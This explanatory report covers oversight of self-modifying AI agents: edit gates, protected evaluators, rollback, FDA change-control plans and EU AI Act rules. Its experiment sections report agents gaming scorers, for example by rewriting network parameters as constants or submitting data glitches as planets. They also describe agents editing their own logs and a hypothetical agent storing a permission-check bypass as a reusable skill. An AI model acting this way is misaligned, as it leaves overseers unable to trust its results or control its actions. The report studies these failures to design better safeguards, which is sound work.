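# Self-modifying AI systems: limits set in advance, audits after each change, and what they can verify

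## What is a self-modifying system, and why is approving it once not enough?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own prompts, memory, tools, code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or learning procedure. The idea predates the working examples. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 was a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Systems in use today rely on tests instead of proofs. Many leave their underlying language model unchanged and edit the harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, memory, tools and control code.

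*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an adjustment as self-evolution only if it meets three conditions: the system's own experience drives the update, the update has a lasting effect on later behaviour, and the system does some of the exploring or learning on its own initiative. An agent that studies its failures and writes a lesson into a file it loads in every later session meets this definition, but a chatbot that follows a new instruction for one conversation does not.

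Oversight of such systems has two parts. An advance limit (ex-ante constraint) is a rule, set before anyone proposes a change, about which changes are allowed and how to check them. In an audit (ex-post audit), someone other than the change's author reviews it afterward against a stated standard.

### A coding agent that edits its own harness

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a language model improve the harness it runs in. One experiment tested MiniMax M2.5 on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. With a starting harness of little more than a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands, the model passed 42.2% of its attempts.

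The loop then ran as follows. The evaluation software ran the agent on one part of the tasks (the held-in set) and grouped the failures that had the same cause. The same model, now in the role of proposer, read these groups and wrote several small edits to the harness. With each edit came a note of the failure it targeted, the part it changed, the effect it should have and what it might break. The software then tested every edited harness on the held-in tasks and on a held-out set whose runs the proposer never saw. Write Δin and Δho for the change in the number of passed tasks on the two sets. The rule accepted an edit only if

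Δin ≥ 0, Δho ≥ 0 and max(Δin, Δho) > 0.

An edit that gained five tasks on one set and lost one on the other therefore failed. Three edits passed. One told the agent to create a first version of the required output file early, one corrected how the agent labelled structured content, and one interrupted it after fifty tool messages and told it to stop repeating itself. The final harness passed 53.9% of tasks.

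This case illustrates most of the terms used in this report. The harness in use is the incumbent, and each edited version that might replace it is a candidate. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects candidates. The lineage is the chain of accepted changes from the original harness to the present one. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the test tasks and the acceptance rule out of the model's reach. Together with the logs, these form the protected layer, which the system may not alter. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, require more generally that a harness that can change never control its own permissions, its grader or its audit logs. The protected layer can be thin. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent may rewrite all of its harness's source code, while a fixed interface underneath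 calls the model, executes commands and records each run.

The *Self-Harness* gate relies on the number of passed tasks, which is a proxy score, a computable stand-in for what people care about. Zhang and colleagues write that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger test. Their published algorithm also merges all the edits accepted in a round without applying the gate's rule to the combination. The next round measures the merged harness, but only as the new incumbent, so a combination that never passed the gate can enter the lineage.

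Shah and Kathrotia, at Google, ran a similar loop on bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, revising one module of the harness at a time. Their gate accepted three edits and rejected one that raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. The rejected edit had improved results on the tasks used for development, but it worsened them on the eight validation tasks and exceeded a cap on computing use. The gated harness solved 16 of 40 new tasks, while the original solved 2. A rewrite of all the modules at once, with no gate, solved 17 but used almost ten times as much text per task. The gate therefore didn't improve accuracy in this comparison, but it did limit computing use. The gated harness also did somewhat better than the full rewrite when the researchers moved both to a stronger model (15 tasks against 12), though 40 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

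### What changes, and what an auditor can inspect

An auditor first has to decide what counts as part of the system. Koch (2026) points out in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that a model does not modify itself when its developer retrains it from outside, but that a system made up of the model and its training pipeline may modify itself. If the boundary changes between reviews, the audit can miss retraining that it would have covered before.

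An auditor can read both prompts and memory as text. A prompt edit shows up in a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions. Memory is harder to audit because a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will shape later decisions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini. Tallam changed the agent's self-description from one calling for careful answers to one calling for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original text. A second model scored how strongly the decisive style showed in five tasks. The unedited agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with memories scored 7.0, and the restored agent scored 5.4. About two-thirds of the shift (0.68) had survived in memory, but an auditor who compared only the original and restored self-descriptions would have found no difference.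 The 0.68 is a rough figure because the test used only five tasks, one model family and an AI judge.

An auditor has more to examine when the changes are to code and tools. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a loop that keeps each component of the harness in a file, attaches to every edit a prediction that the next round can refute, and undoes ineffective edits file by file. Ten rounds raised the harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. But a diff may not show everything an edit does, since one line that installs a plugin can add abilities defined in somebody else's code. As a remedy, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers tying the agent's credentials to cryptographic fingerprints of its prompt, model, tool list and memory, so that any change to these voids the credentials and forces a new authorisation. Somebody still has to work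 out what the change does, because a fingerprint reveals only that something changed.

An auditor can learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights directly, but can save a copy before and after training, test both, and look for differences inside them, a practice known as model diffing. The stated purpose of the training is a poor guide to where to look. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even benign-looking fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) weakened safety behaviour from earlier training. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, finds that changes are easier to audit when they are stored outside the weights.

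The learning procedure can change as well. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the code that solves tasks and the code that rewrites the program into a single editable program. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that edits itself, and keeps an archive of variants instead of one current version, so the lineage branches. An auditor can read the improvement procedure, but its effects appear only in the changes it later produces. A test of present ability can therefore miss large differences in how much agents will improve. In one experiment, the researchers gave a new task, grading Olympiad mathematics, to a fresh agent and to agents that had already evolved on other work. All began with a median score of 0.0. After fifty rounds with each improvement procedure frozen, the best descendants of the fresh agent still had a median of 0.0, while those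 of the evolved agents had 0.630. Transplanting the improvement procedure alone carried over nearly the whole gain (0.620).

Finally, a system might change the gate itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a higher score can then reflect both a different agent and a different criterion. An auditor can separate the two by keeping old versions and rescoring them under both the old gate and the new one. This doesn't settle who approves the new gate. Koch uses the term "evaluative lock" for the problem that adopting a new criterion requires either the old criterion or another one that needs its own justification. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a present AI system revising its own standard of evaluation. The *Hyperagents* experiments kept evaluation fixed, and only a preliminary side experiment let the system change how it picks which variant to modify next.

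### Why one approval does not carry over

A one-time approval applies only to the version that somebody examined. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, robot-safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour is fixed before deployment. They give no clear way to recertify a machine that changes, and the field has no agreed method for auditing an evolved change afterwards. The survey concludes that approval should apply to the update. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) moves toward this by proposing a certificate that a developer would have to renew whenever the agent's specifications or surroundings change, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. Such renewal suits occasional releases but would be hard to sustain for a system that produces a hundred variants in one run. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that such systems may eventually evolve far faster than people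 can audit them.

Mathematical guarantees depend on the same assumption. Classical learning theory can guarantee that a program, given enough data, will predict nearly as well as the best rule in the set it can choose from, provided that set is fixed beforehand. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that fits polynomial curves and raises the maximum degree by one whenever its score on limited data improves. With no cap on the degree, the set of possible curves can grow until the guarantee no longer holds. They prove that, for independent data from an unchanging source, the guarantee holds if and only if everything the system could turn itself into stays within a fixed bound on capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns it can fit.

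A self-modifying system can lose abilities even as its average score rises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, applied four self-improvement methods to two harnesses on two benchmarks and ran each of the sixteen resulting agents eight times on every task. Average success rose in eleven of the sixteen, but every agent failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original agent had solved at least once. One agent gained 5.2 points on average while losing ten of the 53 tasks its predecessor had solved at least once. Some of these losses may be chance, since an agent that solves a task once in eight tries can easily fail all of the next eight. Although the experiments measured abilities rather than safety properties, they show that one can't infer from a higher average that any particular behaviour has survived.

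Limits set in advance reduce what a reviewer has to check. In *Self-Harness*, the model could edit only declared points in one configuration file, so a reviewer did not have to check whether an edit had changed the weights or the grader. For this to work, software has to enforce the limit, because stating it in instructions is not enough. In one arm of Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the harness added a written rule against finishing with an empty or untested patch, and the share of such exits on one set of twenty tasks rose from 15% to 30%. In the gated harness, code that blocked these exits reduced the share to zero.

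Audits are meant to catch problems that the limits allow. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task, and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. The rules permit storing skills, and a gate that only counts finished tasks would not block this one. Someone would discover the problem only by reading the skill afterwards or tracing the later work that relied on it.

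### Four claims an audit can make

An auditor who approves a change may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the record of the change is accurate, that the change stayed within the limits, that a stated property still holds, or that the property will hold after later changes.

The first claim to check is that the record is true, because the other claims depend on it. For each candidate, *Self-Harness* records the parts changed, the scores on both sets of tasks, the number of repeats and the decision. Such a record is only as reliable as its protection from tampering. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of commercial coding agents which found that the agents could alter or delete their own local logs.

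When the limits name files or permissions, the auditor can check compliance mostly by comparing what changed with what was allowed to change. Limits on effects are harder to check. An edit to a tool list may touch no forbidden file and still expand what the agent can do in every later action. A change can also comply with the limits and still make the results worse. Raising the turn limit from 12 to 18 lowered the validation score, although the loop was allowed to revise the module that contained it.

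To claim that a property still holds, the auditor has to name the property and measure it in the same way before and after. Gong and colleagues write the comparison as

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*),

where r is the measured risk for one property, such as the rate of unauthorised actions, Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ are the versions before and after the change, and J\* and E\* are an evaluator and a test environment that stay the same for both. A positive value means that measured risk went up, though it does not prove that the change was the cause. The result covers only the property measured. The gate in *Self-Harness* measured passed tasks, so its verdicts carry no information about, say, whether the agent leaks passwords. If the standard includes not leaking passwords, the gate could accept a candidate that does leak them, which would be a false acceptance: the acceptance of a candidate that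 fails the standard.

No test of the present version can establish the claim about later changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) gives the example of a system that still passes today's tests after an edit that makes future human corrections less effective. Auditors would therefore also need to test whether corrections still work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* similarly distinguishes a benchmark run on a frozen snapshot, which is evidence about one version, from the history of a live lineage, which is evidence about the process that keeps producing versions. In *Hyperagents*, that process can itself be edited, so a clean history is weaker evidence than it would be for a system whose improvement procedure stays fixed.

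## How do medical-device and EU rules approve changes in advance?

Medical regulators have a procedure for approving software that will keep changing. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally get a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can be such a change, so a company that retrains its model often would have to apply repeatedly. A law of December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

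The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what a plan should contain. Its recommendations are not binding, although the law behind them is. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the new version, which still has a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

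### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting new inputs (such as the patient's age or images from a different camera), and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether software will install it automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these can change the device.

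The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining.
- **Performance:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
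- **Updates:** how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The performance tests should compare the modified device with both the original and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up over repeated approvals, a problem known as bio-creep. If the modified device fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This leaves some room for judgement because the manufacturer investigates its own failure. The FDA's only question about rollback is whether the manufacturer will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

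The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The *Self-Harness* loop had no such step. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes, so it can only predict how they will interact. The FDA therefore also recommends testing the whole device after each change and, where applicable, with the changes combined.

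### Changes inside and outside the plan

A change is inside the plan only if the plan lists it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. The manufacturer then documents the change in its own quality records, updates the labelling and releases the new version. The FDA approves the protocol in advance but does not review the result before release. It also does not intend to re-review the change if the manufacturer later seeks authorisation for something else on the same device. The plan therefore sets strong limits in advance but is a weak audit on its own, because nobody independent has to check the finished change.

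The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, four of which appear here.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim that the device can now predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
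| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Feeding-tube software for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |

A listed change falls outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it with an unapproved method. In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the manufacturer had altered the method for deciding which answers were correct.

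A device released in breach of its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or a court injunction. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. Under this system, the regulator approves a new gate, and the old gate stays in force until then.

### A worked example: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes the software.

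Version 1 used only the scan. The update made one pre-specified change by adding a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out). Version 2 combines the outputs of the two networks. If any of the extra information is missing, version 2 uses the version 1 model alone.

The update had to meet the targets set for the original device: sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears. The plan also required evidence that version 2 was not much worse than version 1. For each measure, the test was

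lower confidence limit of (version 2 − version 1) > −10 percentage points.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 (a sensitivity of 44.6%), and version 1 detected 34 (41.0%). Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 2 correctly cleared 191 (a specificity of 88.0%), and version 1 cleared 188 (86.6%). Version 2 passed, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points for sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 for specificity.

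These results are good evidence that the update did not make either measure much worse, but they do not establish an improvement, since both intervals include zero. The margin is also generous, because a ten-point fall in sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 detects.

The results of the same 300 patients had supported the original authorisation. Reusing them makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot explain differences between versions. It also creates a risk that developers gradually learn what works on these particular patients, and the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that no test patient appeared in the training data and acknowledge that the study is not a new external validation. The risk is modest with two versions, but it would grow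 if the company tested dozens of candidates on the same patients.

The safeguards after release are less definite. Fibresolve falls back to version 1 when information is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients, but not when performance is poor. The paper mentions monitoring for declining performance but names no result that would trigger a rollback. The FDA's general rules define more clearly when a new submission is needed. For example, IMVARIA would have to submit again to offer Fibresolve for a different disease or to change how it establishes the correct diagnosis in its tests.

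Few manufacturers use such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). They found a list of modifications reported for 90% of these plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The figures do not show how the listed changes divide between retraining, new inputs and new patient groups. Dabek and colleagues conclude that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not expect to make changes large enough to need a plan.

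### The EU rule on pre-determined changes

The EU's AI Act has a much shorter version of the same idea. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

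Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the documentation to describe the planned changes in detail and to include the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

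*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act sets no standard for how detailed the description of planned changes must be, and treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model to borrow from. A provider could write only "monthly retraining on new scans", or could specify the data, the acceptance thresholds and the parts of the model that may change. It is unclear from the Act whether the shorter description would be enough. Medical-device makers face a further difficulty because the EU's separate device regulation has no directly equivalent concept of substantial modification.

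The EU rule may also involve less outside scrutiny. Article 43(2) lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the company that wants to make the changes also approves the list of changes.

The exemption will begin to matter later than originally planned, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms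 that medical devices belong to the later group.

Article 43 is in section 5, which was not postponed, and the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But a conformity assessment checks a system against the requirements in section 2. Until those requirements apply, providers have little to assess and little use for the exemption, so in practice it starts on the 2027 and 2028 dates.

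### Could such plans cover open-ended systems?

Advance approval works for Fibresolve because the software has one fixed use, its outcome is measurable (doctors had surgical tissue to support the diagnosis in 94.7% of the test cases), and the company could say beforehand what it would change. A self-modifying agent may meet only some of these conditions, or none. An agent that fixes bugs in one company's software has a fairly narrow purpose and a measurable outcome, but nobody can list its edits in advance. The limits in *Self-Harness* specified where edits could occur, which is much less than the FDA expects from a description of modifications.

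Supporters of extending this approach to agents can reply that a plan need not list every change in detail. Fibresolve's plan fixed the inputs, the method and the required performance, but the FDA did not know in advance what weights training would give the new network. A plan for an agent could similarly define a range of permitted edits and a test that every edit must pass, much as the FDA suggests boundaries for automatic updates. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American society of surgeons, supports change plans for surgical software that learns continuously, and warns that without them regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. That argument is even stronger for agents that change faster than any regulator could review them.

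Opponents can point out that the FDA's model does not go nearly this far. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The restriction on use is particularly hard to apply to general-purpose agents. When the hypothetical patient monitor gained the ability to predict instability, the manufacturer needed a new submission before it could claim that ability on the label. A general-purpose agent that gains an ability can use it in its next task, whatever its label says. If the approved use is as broad as "help with work on a computer", hardly any new ability falls outside it.

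Harm from edits to an agent is also harder to measure. Fibresolve can do harm by missing the disease or by wrongly reporting it, and the test measured both. An edit to an agent's tools or instructions can do harm that its test does not measure, as with the coding agent that stores a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. Approving a range of edits makes this worse because a reviewer who has not seen the individual changes has to rely more on the test, and a wider range requires the test to cover more kinds of harm.

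The case for extending advance approval to self-modifying agents is therefore strongest when an agent has a narrow job, a short list of editable parts and a test that covers the main ways it could do harm. Edits to wording or to the order of steps could go ahead if they pass the approved test, while a new tool, a wider permission or any change to the evaluator would fall outside the plan and need a reviewer's approval. The company that runs the agent would have to be responsible for following the plan, because the agent itself faces no penalty comparable to the product seizures that a device manufacturer risks by ignoring its plan.

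## How can limits be built into a system that edits itself?

Legal penalties do not deter an agent, so its developers have to build the limits into software. Some limits restrict what an edit may change, and others govern how the system tests and adopts the edit.

### Limits on what an edit may touch

The simplest limit is a list of editable parts. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), agents on two of three benchmarks could edit only a folder of skills, which are stored instructions for recurring tasks. On the third, they could also edit the system prompt and add entries to memory. Tools and evaluation files were read-only on all three. *Agentic Harness Engineering* also locks the model settings, so an agent cannot raise its score by switching to a stronger model or giving itself a larger reasoning budget.

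An owner can also change which edits the system is allowed to make. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has been rewriting its own code while talking to the public since February 2026. Its owner chooses among three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the agent's code, "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" also allows edits to those files, subject to review. The agent made 1,085 changes to itself in 161 days. A panel of language models reviews proposed changes and has blocked 63.5% of recent ones, though Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots.

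Because a fixed list can rule out improvements that nobody thought of, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* limits the size of edits instead, from 500 new lines of code in the first round down to 100 in the fifth. In earlier trials without this limit, the harness had filled up with code that helped only on individual tasks. A size limit does not replace a performance test, however. The software checks that each new version runs, but not that it scores better, and one of the four models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended with a harness that scored below the original. Two others improved their harnesses by about five points on new tasks.

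Some systems allow changes to only one component at a time. If an edit changes both a prompt and a tool and the score falls, a reviewer can't easily tell which change caused the drop. However, a system with this rule will miss improvements that need two changes at once.

### Limits on testing and adoption

Developers usually test a candidate version in a sandbox, an environment that cuts a program off from the rest of the machine. Telling the agent which folders to use is not enough. In early Ouroboros tests, the agent inherited its operator's home directory, and its retries could leave files on the operator's real desktop.

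The grader also has to be out of the agent's reach. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) points out that an agent that can predict which changes will be accepted can optimise for acceptance instead of the goal. Tests that agents write themselves are also unreliable. In the experiments in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents raised their scores on such tests without improving the strategy they actually used. One safeguard is to add the grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished working.

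A spending cap limits the damage from an agent that runs for too long, if the agent cannot raise the cap. The Ouroboros agent, which has used $110,600 worth of model calls, cannot change its cap with its ordinary tools.

A system can adopt a new version provisionally after it passes its tests, keeping the old version ready. In *Exo* (2026), a protected program called the guardian builds each new version of the agent and activates it only if it passes a check. By default the guardian checks only that the code builds, though a developer could have it observe the new version's behaviour for longer. Exo can roll back the agent's code, its stored state and its sandbox separately. An operator may need to restore more than the edited file, since in Tallam's experiment most of a personality change survived in memory after the original text was restored. Rollback can't reverse effects outside the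 system, such as an email the agent has already sent.

Finally, a system can send some edits to a person for approval. *HarnessX* (2026) has a setting that does this for edits above a chosen level of risk, but its automated experiments never used this setting.

### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that combines most of these limits. Over six days in October 2026, the agent worked on fourteen problems and improved on the published results for four open problems in quantum information.

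The system has two parts. The genome contains what the agent may change: its prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons, and the procedure by which it proposes edits. The kernel contains the scorers, hidden test data, version archive, budget and gate. Ganesan put anything in the kernel that would let the agent change its own grade.

An edit to the genome first goes through a check of file paths. The kernel rejects the edit without testing it if it touches more than 12 files, reaches outside the genome, or alters a kernel file by even one byte. Otherwise the kernel runs the candidate on held-in and held-out programming tasks and accepts it if

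Δin ≥ −0.03, Δho ≥ −0.03 and cost of candidate ≤ 1.5 × cost of incumbent,

where Δin and Δho now measure changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule tolerates a small loss because scores vary by chance. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, since such a large jump may come from a flaw in the test.

Only one edit has reached this gate. The system proposed adding to its playbook four lessons from its first sixteen runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the cost rose by a factor of 2.02, so the kernel rejected the edit. All the discoveries therefore came from the original genome, and nothing has yet tested the ban on kernel edits or the 0.3 threshold in practice.

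The experiments tested the scorers much more thoroughly. Agents gamed them four times, usually within one round of attempts:

- An agent reduced the official size of a neural network by rewriting some of its parameters as constants.
- A formula for partial credit gave an invalid answer a higher score than a valid one.
- In a search for planets, agents submitted glitches in the data as planets passing in front of their stars.
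- After Ganesan tightened the planet rules, an agent submitted 279 claims in categories where the credit had no upper limit.

None of these cases required access to the kernel. The agents found errors in scorers that they could not alter, and hiding the data did not always help. When Ganesan rescored one set of planet claims under stricter rules, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75, because the same faulty rules had produced both. In two of the four cases the agents disclosed the trick in their own notes or messages, so reading these is an easy way to catch some gaming. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data but did not search the records systematically for one.

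A person must normally approve an evaluator written by an agent before the system uses it. In autonomous mode, three machine checks replace that approval. The kernel first runs the evaluator on cases with known answers. A second agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the evaluator will accept, and the kernel replays each attempt. After the search, a third agent that has never seen the evaluator checks the final result with its own code.

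In the first of three autonomous runs, these checks prevented a false discovery. The agent that set the task had cited 215 as the record for a coding problem, but the second agent found a public solution of 223. In another run, the evaluator scored solutions in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught the error. The aim was a sorting network with fewer than 180 comparators, but a network with 179 would have scored 0.364, lower than the existing record's 0.455. The checks had shown that the evaluator accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not that it ranked better networks higher. No agent found a better network, so the error did no harm.

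### Three other gates

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has evaluated thousands of edits, whereas the Infinity Machine's gate evaluated one. When the agent runs into trouble, it writes itself a new rule, which takes effect provisionally. The software then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two in which some measure was satisfactory. The rule becomes permanent if it improves the targeted measure by at least 0.05 in one failed session and lowers no measure by 0.05 or more in any session.

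The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay caused 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of these (55%) the rule had fixed the original problem but damaged something that worked before. A gate that tested only the original problem would have accepted all 211. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate used a weaker test, whether the problem recurred in the next three sessions, and rejected nothing.

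It is less clear how much the gate improves overall performance. Agents with the harness scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that adopts every rule at once, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. The system also took 1.7 to 7 times as long to run.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes safety part of the test for accepting an edit. The system edits one safety prompt or set of skills at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It accepts an edit only if the average reward rises by a set amount and safety, ordinary usefulness and the quality of execution don't get worse. It also trains the model's weights so that the model uses the edited harness.

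With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the success rate of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and files fell from 2.37% to 0.79%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the harm score fell from 56.45 to 12.27. But the score on harmless requests also fell, from 83.09 to 71.31. When Mao and colleagues updated only the skills, not the weights, it fell to 77.46, about half of that loss. Edits can therefore pass a test for usefulness and still make an agent less useful on tasks outside that test.

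*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE; Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies different rules to different kinds of edit. The model may freely try changes to listed prompts, memory and search tools, and the software keeps those that do best on validation tasks. With the resulting harness, an 8-billion-parameter model diagnosed diseases from descriptions of symptoms with 86.98% accuracy, matching the 86.8% of a 120-billion-parameter model whose harness a separate coding agent had designed. HASE can also edit its evaluator, but only when an outside evaluator that it cannot edit has shown the current one to be wrong.

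### A sample change policy

A company that runs a bug-fixing agent could combine these mechanisms in a short policy:

1. The agent may edit its prompts and skills and add to its memory.
2. The agent may not change the grader, tests, logs, permissions, choice of model, spending cap or this policy, and may not read the hidden tests. Software rejects any edit that tries to, without testing it.
3. Each edit changes one component and names the failure it should fix.
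4. Software tests each edit in a sandbox. The edit passes if neither the visible nor the hidden score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost rises by no more than half.
5. A person must approve any edit that gives the agent a new tool or access to new data, accounts or websites, and any edit that raises a score by more than 0.3. In doubtful cases this rule applies.
6. An accepted edit is on trial for 50 tasks, and the old version stays ready.
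7. Only a person may change anything listed in rule 2.

The numbers in rules 4 and 5 come from the Infinity Machine, and the choice of 50 tasks for the trial is arbitrary. Rule 5 also follows *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which recommends human approval for changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the review requirements.

In one permitted edit, the agent adds a skill with an instruction to reproduce each bug with a failing test before writing a fix. The edit changes one skill file, raises the hidden score from 0.68 to 0.70, and increases the cost by 20%. The software adopts the edit on trial.

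The agent notices that the grader stops every test after 60 seconds, although some correct fixes need 90, and tries to raise the limit. The software rejects the edit under rule 2, even though the agent may be right that the limit should be higher. The agent can report the problem, but a person has to fix it.

Some edits are ambiguous. Suppose the agent writes a skill that downloads missing software packages from a public website. The skill is in an editable folder, and the agent could already run commands, so a check of file paths would allow the edit. But the agent would run strangers' code in later tasks. Under rule 5, the edit goes to a person, who might approve downloads from a list of trusted packages.

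### Limits on files do not limit behaviour

The main weakness of lists of editable parts, as the ambiguous edit shows, is that a few words in a permitted file can change everything the agent does afterwards. Rule 5 works only if a person or program recognises the effect those words will have.

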